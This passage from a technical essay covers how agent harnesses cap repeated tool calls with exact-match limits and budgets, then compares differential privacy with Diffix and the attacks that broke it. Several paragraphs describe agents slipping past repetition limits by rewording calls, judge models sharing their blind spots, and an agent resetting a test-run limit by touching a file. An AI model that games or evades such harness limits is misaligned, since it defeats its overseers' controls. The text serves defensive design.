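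Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about methods for keeping AI systems safe. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, and in one case in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated.

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, without discussing the task among themselves. The researchers ran every program on a million test cases. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But several programs failed on the same case substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent,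 and in some cases eight failed together.

People tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work separately, and this can happen with repetition limits too. Two teams writing matching rules separately may both remember to ignore capital letters but forget about synonyms. The training data filters described earlier shared such a blind spot, and even together they missed most of the reworded problems.

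Using a language model as one of the layers doesn't guarantee independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. If an agent mistakes a reworded search for a new one, a judge built on a related model may do the same.

An average miss rate also understates the risk when an agent can keep trying. Suppose two independent filters together miss 1% of rewordings, and the agent tries different rewordings at random. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99ⁿ after n attempts, which is 18% after 20 attempts and 63% after 100. An agent that learns from refusals could succeed in fewer attempts. A budget that counts every attempt limits how many rewordings the agent can try.

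A budget of B limits the agent to B calls even if exact matching never recognises a repeat, because every reworded call still adds one to the total. This combined bound doesn't depend on the two limits failing independently. Both can still fail together for reasons other than rewording, for example if the harness stores both counts in one file and loses it in a crash, so that both start again from zero.

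Restarts can have the same effect. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, a file was missing and had no backup, and the system retried the step five times without calling its repair program. If each attempt had its own allowance of 200 calls, the original attempt and five retries could have used 1,200 calls.

### Charging for refused and uncertain calls

The bound of B calls applies only to calls that the harness runs. If refused calls don't count toward the budget, an agent can repeat one query forever. The first two searches reach the archive, and the harness refuses the rest. This protects the archive, but the run never ends, and the model still uses computing power to write each refused call, as it did in Chen and colleagues' test.

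A harness should therefore count refused calls against some limit, and which one depends on what the budget protects. A refused search puts no load on the archive, so a budget that protects the archive can ignore it, but a budget for the model's computing should include it. The simplest solution is to keep two counts, one for executed calls and one for refused calls. With limits of 20 and 3, no run can exceed 23 calls. An agent that repeats one query word for word would stop after five calls, two executed and three refused.

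A low limit on refusals can end a run that might have recovered. An agent working through 25 invoices could easily repeat three old searches after its harness summarised the record of them. Returning the stored result with each refusal gives the agent what it needs to continue, and the harness could reset the refusal count after a few new calls. The budget of 20 would still apply, but total attempts could then exceed 23, so the harness also needs a cap on all attempts.

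Bui's harness adds each fingerprint to its list before checking for repeats, so refused calls count towards the threshold. The printed algorithm then checks the whole list, not just the new call. Taken literally, it would stop even the new calls of an agent that changed course after a third repeat, until one of the old fingerprints dropped off the list. Bui describes a milder rule, in which the harness pauses only if the same call recurs. A designer can get the milder rule by checking only the new call's fingerprint.

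Some calls, such as a payment that times out, end without a clear result. Refunding the budget in these cases could let the agent spend the same money twice. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, releases reserved budget only when it is certain that the call never started. Otherwise it charges a cautious estimate. *KedgeFlow* (2026), a system for controlling agents in companies, also keeps the charge when the outcome is unknown and never refunds it automatically. Both rules waste some budget on calls that did nothing, but they keep the cap reliable.

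### The order of the checks

If the harness refuses a call under one limit, that call shouldn't count toward the other. Suppose the archive also has a rate limit that refills every minute. The agent sends "Marlow invoice 4471" twice while the rate limit is exhausted, and the harness refuses both calls. If the harness had already added them to the exact-match count, the agent couldn't send the query after the rate limit refilled, even though the archive had never run it.

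Stripe avoids this problem with its keys. It saves a result only once the operation has begun, so a customer whose request hit a rate limit can try again with the same key. A harness can follow the same principle:

1. Count the attempt, and end the run if the agent has no attempts left.
2. Work out the call's key. If the key has reached its limit, return the stored result or a refusal.
3. Check whether the budget can cover the call, and refuse it if not.
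4. Add one to the key's count and deduct the call from the budget.
5. Record the call and send it.

As with a budget that several agents share, the harness must complete steps 2 to 4 for one call before it starts on the next.

If the system looks for a stored result before checking the budget, an agent that has used all its searches can still see an old result again. This adds no load to the archive and may help the agent write its answer.

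The budget needs an exception for payments. If the agent's last permitted call is a payment that times out and the harness ends the run, nobody knows whether the supplier has the money. The harness should keep a few calls in reserve to check the outcome or retry with the original key. The retry can't cause a second payment as long as the service still has the key on record.

### Choosing m and B

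For an act that must not happen twice, m should be 1 and the key should be based on the act's effect. For a search, m should be high enough to allow retries after temporary faults. If each attempt fails with a probability of 10%, and failures are independent, two attempts will both fail 1% of the time, and three will all fail 0.1% of the time. But if an archive is down for an hour, three quick attempts will all fail. Waiting between attempts may then help more than raising m.

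Some useful calls, such as running a program's tests, are repeated many times. A limit of two would stop a coding agent after its second test run. The designer can raise the limit m for that tool, or reset its count whenever the agent edits the program. With resets, the agent could get around the limit by adding a space to a file before each test. The total budget would still count both the edits and the tests.

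A designer should base B on runs that succeeded. Four models in Li's experiments averaged 8.7 calls per task without special safeguards, and the cap was 40, about 4.6 times as many. An average isn't enough to set B, since a few long tasks may need far more calls. The designer could check how many calls the longest 1% of successful runs used and set B a little above that. Runs that an earlier cap cut short should be examined separately, because some might have succeeded with more calls.

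Exact matching stops an agent that uses k wordings before the budget does only when m × k is less than B. With m = 2 and B = 20, that means fewer than ten wordings. Lowering m to 1 raises the threshold to 20 but allows no retries. If an agent can always find another wording, changing m makes no difference, and only lowering B reduces the number of repeats.

A designer can therefore check whether exact matching and a budget are enough. They are enough if the longest useful run needs 60 calls and the archive can handle 60 copies of one search. If the archive can handle only 10 copies, no choice of m and B will both permit the long run and guarantee that an agent can't exceed 10 by rewording the search. The designer then needs a key that tracks each call's effect more closely, or a tool that accepts fewer ways of making the same request.

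## Repeated questions to a private database

Systems that answer questions about confidential records also combine exact matching with a budget, and their guarantees have been fully analyzed mathematically. A hospital might let researchers count its patients without reading their files. Releasing only counts doesn't ensure privacy, as the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork explains in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*. An analyst can ask how many people in the database have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. Both questions cover a large group, but subtracting the second answer from the first reveals whether Mr. X has the trait.

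The database can hide him by adding random noise to each count. Suppose the noise averages zero, has a standard deviation of 10, and is drawn independently for each answer. If the analyst asks a question n times and averages the answers, the average has a standard deviation of 10/√n, which falls to 1 after 100 times and to 0.1 after 10,000. With 10,000 answers to each sickle cell question, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the analyst can easily tell whether the true difference is 0 or 1.

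### Why storing answers doesn't solve it

An obvious remedy is to store the first noisy answer and return it whenever the same question is asked again. A hundred repeats would then all give the same number, and averaging them would not remove any of the noise.

Dwork argues that this fails because differently worded questions can be equivalent. Francis (2021), in *Specification of Diffix Dogwood*, gives the conditions "age = 10" and "age + 1 = 11" as an example. The analyst could go on to "age + 2 = 12", and a hundred such wordings would bring the standard deviation down to 1 again. The database could simplify the arithmetic before comparing questions, but in a rich enough query language, no algorithm can decide whether two queries are equivalent. (Rice's theorem gives the same result for programs.)

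Even a perfect test for equivalent questions wouldn't protect the records, because an analyst can also learn them from questions that are all different. Suppose each person has a secret value of 0 or 1, and no answer is off by more than E. The analyst asks for the total over every possible group of people, then searches for a list of values that fits every answer to within E, which must exist because the true list fits.

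For the group of people whose true value is 0, the totals of the analyst's list and the true list are both within E of the database's answer, so they differ by at most 2E. Every true value in this group is 0, so the analyst's list is wrong about at most 2E of its members. The same reasoning applies to the people whose true value is 1, so the list has at most 4E mistakes altogether. If a database of 10,000 people gives answers that are off by at most 24, the analyst would get at least 99% of the values right.

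Nobody could ask about every group that can be formed from 10,000 people. But Dwork cites later results in which an analyst needs only a number of questions proportional to the number of people, provided most of the noise is small compared with the square root of the number of people. Because the analyst never repeats a question, a repetition limit would not help.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the answers. A randomised system K has ε-differential privacy if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and any set S of possible answers,

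P(K(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(K(D′) in S)

If ε is 0.1, removing your record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.105, whatever else the analyst knows. Dwork suggests values of ε such as 0.01, 0.1 or, in some cases, ln 3 (about 1.1).

A survey technique for embarrassing yes-or-no questions shows what ε = ln 3 means. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads they toss again and answer according to the second toss. Someone whose true answer is yes says yes with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3.

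A database can provide the same kind of guarantee for a count by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, whose probability density at z is proportional to e^(−ε|z|). Removing one person changes the true count by at most 1, so the noise needs to shift by at most 1 to produce the same answer. That shift changes the noise's density by a factor of at most e^ε. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or 14.1 when ε is 0.1.

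### Why the costs add up

Suppose the analyst gets one answer at a cost of ε₁ and another at a cost of ε₂. The probability of a particular pair of answers is

P(a₁, a₂) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ given a₁)

Removing one record changes the first factor by at most e^ε₁. It changes the second factor by at most e^ε₂, even if the analyst chooses the second question after seeing a₁. The product therefore changes by at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂). Repeating this step extends the result to any number of answers.

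The database's operator can therefore set a limit on total privacy loss, called a privacy budget, and subtract each answer's loss from it. With a budget of 1 and a loss of 0.1 per answer, the analyst gets ten answers. The proof doesn't depend on what the questions are, so it holds whether the analyst asks ten unrelated questions, repeats one question ten times, or words it ten different ways.

Repeating a question is also a poor use of the budget. The average of ten answers that each use 0.1 of the budget has a standard deviation of 4.5, compared with 1.4 for a single answer that uses all of it.

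The proof also holds no matter who asks the questions. Thirty analysts who pool their answers can't exceed a budget that belongs to the database, but if each has a separate budget, they can multiply the total, just as the team in the ImageNet contest multiplied its submissions by opening extra accounts.

Privacy loss depends on how much one person can affect an answer, so it doesn't always grow with the number of questions. For example, a table that counts the people in each of eleven income ranges causes no more privacy loss than a single count, because each person falls into only one range.

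### Why stored answers still help

Once the database has released a noisy answer, releasing that same answer again reveals nothing new, because the analyst could have written it down. Repeating a stored answer therefore uses none of the budget. Suppose each new answer uses 0.1 of a budget of 1. The table gives the standard deviation of the average that the analyst can obtain.

| What the analyst sends | Stored answers only | Budget only | Both |
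|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, 100 times | 14.1 | 4.5 | 14.1 |
| 100 equivalent wordings | 1.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Storing answers doesn't stop an agent from rewording a question to get a new answer, but the budget limits how many new answers it can get. With the budget alone, an honest analyst who reruns the same report ten times uses it up. If answers are also stored, the ten reruns use 0.1 in total and leave enough for nine other questions.

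This is less restrictive than the combined bound for a harness, which also counted verbatim repeats towards the total. It also removes the need to decide whether two questions are equivalent. If the database doesn't recognise a rewording, it counts the answer as a new one, and the privacy guarantee still holds.

Storing answers saves more of the privacy budget when people repeat questions more often. *Turbo* (Kostopoulou, Tholoniat and colleagues, 2023) simulated 70,000 questions about bicycle rentals, drawn from a pool of 2,485. If stored answers were reused for exact repeats, at most 2,485 of the 70,000 questions would use any of the budget. With a pool of 34,425 questions about Covid tests, exact repeats were much rarer and storing answers saved less.

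Their system adds a wider kind of matching, which uses the noisy answers already given to analysts to estimate the whole database. It answers new questions from that estimate when the estimate seems good enough. Before releasing such an answer, it makes a noisy check against the real data. The check uses budget only if it fails, and then it uses four times as much as an ordinary answer. Compared with exact matching alone, the system used 1.7 times less budget on the bicycle questions and 16.7 times less on the Covid questions when every Covid question was equally likely.

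Other systems reuse answers for related questions. A system that has stored a noisy count of 130 flu cases can also use it to answer whether there were more than 100 cases or more than 120. In *ReBound*, Lahjouji and colleagues (2026) tested reuse on two simulated sessions of ten questions each about New York taxi trips. Within fixed budgets, the system answered only four questions in one session and three in the other without reuse, but all ten in both with it. *Cache Me If You Can* (2022) describes a similar system that uses more of the budget only when a stored answer isn't accurate enough for the new request.

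### Diffix and its unlimited questions

Diffix, a commercial system that the company Aircloak developed with researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, tried to do without a budget. It let each analyst ask any number of questions. To prevent analysts from averaging out the noise, it tied the noise to the question, so a repeated question got the same noise.

*Diffix-Birch* (Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea of generating noise from the text of a query back to earlier work by Dorothy Denning and colleagues. Denning's group already knew the method's weakness: an analyst can get fresh noise each time by adding conditions that don't affect the answer, such as "age < 1000".

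Diffix responded by adding two layers of noise to the answer for each condition in the question. The static layer depends only on the condition, so "age = 34" adds the same random number whenever it appears in a question. The dynamic layer depends on both the condition and the exact set of people the whole question selects. Each layer has a standard deviation of 1, so for a question with five conditions, the total noise has a standard deviation of √10, about 3.2. Diffix also withholds counts of very few people.

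In repetition-limit terms, the static layer's key is close to exact text, while the dynamic layer's key includes the question's effect on the current data. The dynamic layer's key gave the analyst a new source of information, even though it seems like the better key.

### The attack of 2019

Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2019), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, used pairs of questions to find out whether a key had changed. Suppose an attacker knows five facts about Bob that together fit nobody else in the database, and wants to know whether he has HIV. The first question counts people who match four of the facts and don't have HIV. The second counts only those among them who don't match the fifth fact. Bob is the only person who could be in the first group but not the second.

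If Bob has HIV, he is in neither group, so both questions select the same people. The noise for their shared conditions is then identical and cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. Only the noise from the extra condition remains, with a variance of 2. If Bob doesn't have HIV, the groups differ by one person and the dynamic noise doesn't cancel. The difference then has an average of 1 and a variance of 12.

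One pair gives only weak evidence. The attacker can get more evidence by leaving out a different fact each time, and by also asking about people who do have HIV. With five facts, this gives ten pairs, or 20 questions.

The attack differs from simple rewording because the two questions in a pair have different meanings, so even a perfect test for equivalence would treat them as different. The attacker can tell from the noise whether the two groups are the same, without averaging it away to find an exact count.

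A second version of the attack does reword the questions, by adding dummy conditions that leave the selected group unchanged, such as "age is not 15" in a database of adults. If Bob has HIV, the difference between the two answers stays the same whichever dummy condition the attacker adds, but otherwise it varies.

Gadotti and colleagues tested both versions of the attack on their own implementation of Diffix's published design. On real datasets, the first version correctly inferred the secret for 64% to 69% of the people whom the known facts uniquely identified, compared with 50% for guessing. The second was right for 87% to 97% of all people in four datasets, one of which was partly synthetic. The attacker had to know a lot about each person, from 6 facts in a set of phone records to 40 in a census dataset.

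The second version took a median of 304 questions per person. A variant that asked fewer questions used at most 32, and was 91.7% accurate on the 55.4% of people it could target, so a plain cap of 32 questions would not have stopped it. A privacy budget of 1, divided equally among 32 counts, would require noise with a standard deviation of 45 in each count, far more than Diffix added.

### How the developers responded

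The developers acknowledged the first version of the attack but called it impractical, because the datasets they had analysed rarely met its conditions. Gadotti and colleagues replied that some real datasets met them, and that an attacker using the second version could check whether its assumptions held.

Aircloak then proposed removing from a query any conditions that had little effect. Gadotti and Rocher objected, in conference slides also titled *When the Signal is in the Noise*, that this left the main weakness in place and might add another. The system would have to look at the data to decide which conditions to remove. If it always dropped "age is not 15", for example, an analyst could infer that the database held no 15-year-olds.

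By 2021, the developers had settled on a different rule, which Francis describes. Each column has a list of up to 200 common values, each shared by at least ten people, and an analyst may exclude a value only if it is on the list. This rules out most dummy conditions of this kind. Diffix also stopped using dynamic noise for ranges and restricted arithmetic. For the "age + 1 = 11" problem, it generated the noise from the values that a condition actually selected.

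An analyst could still rephrase some queries to get different noise for the same people. If a column contains only "ABCDE" and "FGHIJ", excluding values that begin with "A", then "AB", then "ABC" selects the same people each time, but the noise differs. Francis acknowledges this and states that no known attack can exploit it.

Other researchers had found different attacks in the meantime. According to *QueryCheetah* (2024), these could reveal whether a person was in the database, or reconstruct its contents, but needed far more questions. *QuerySnout* (2022) used a program to search automatically for revealing combinations of questions. The attacks it found matched or outperformed those that experts had designed against Diffix. Analysis of the results suggested that the program had found the same weakness as the experts and exploited it more effectively. If a designer blocks the known combinations,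 such a program can therefore search for others.

### When the budget runs out

The developers of Diffix avoided a budget because, as Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues argued in 2018, it "severely limits the utility" of differential privacy. They knew of only two systems in operation, at Google and Apple, and considered the privacy loss in both effectively unlimited. An analyst exploring unfamiliar data may need to ask hundreds of questions and can't know beforehand which ones will matter.

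If each question used half the remaining budget, the budget would never reach zero, but the noise would double each time. With a starting budget of 1, the standard deviation of the noise would be 2.8 for the first count and 1,448 for the tenth.

Kostopoulou and colleagues reply that running out affects any system that releases many statistics about sensitive data, whether or not it uses differential privacy. The reconstruction argument applies to all of them. A system without a budget can keep answering, but sufficiently accurate answers will eventually expose the records.

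The loss of accuracy also matters less for large groups, because the noise doesn't grow with the database. Noise with a standard deviation of 45 makes a count of 50 people useless but is negligible in a count of 100,000. Differential privacy has spread since 2018. The US Census Bureau used it for the redistricting data from its 2020 census, and LinkedIn uses it for statistics it shares with marketers.

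But a budget only works if its total is small and queries stop when it runs out. Kostopoulou and colleagues report that one LinkedIn system resets its budget when it runs out, which loses the overall guarantee. They describe a total of 1 as acceptable, yet ran their main tests with a total of 10, at which a single record can change the probability of a given answer by a factor of up to about 22,000. Lahjouji and colleagues simulated sessions with budgets of 10 and 15. *QuerySnout* also attacked a simple system that adds Laplace noise, and achieved near-optimal accuracy at totals of 5 and 10.

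Gadotti and colleagues accept that differential privacy is often impractical for general analysis. They suggest that systems without it should combine several defences, such as identifying each analyst, watching for suspicious sequences of questions, charging for each question and allowing fewer kinds of condition in a question.

In *Diffix Elm*, Francis, Probst-Eide and colleagues describe a later version of Diffix that takes the last of these much further, reducing the query language to little more than counting people by category. They acknowledge that earlier versions were never widely used, which they attribute to their being hard to evaluate, install and use. The new version still allows unlimited questions. They describe its protection as weaker than differential privacy with a low ε, because it assumes that attackers rarely have certain kinds of knowledge, but consider its answers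 more useful for most purposes.

The evidence for that protection is that the developers tried every attack they knew. The proof behind a privacy budget also covers attacks nobody has thought of, provided the software implements the budget correctly.
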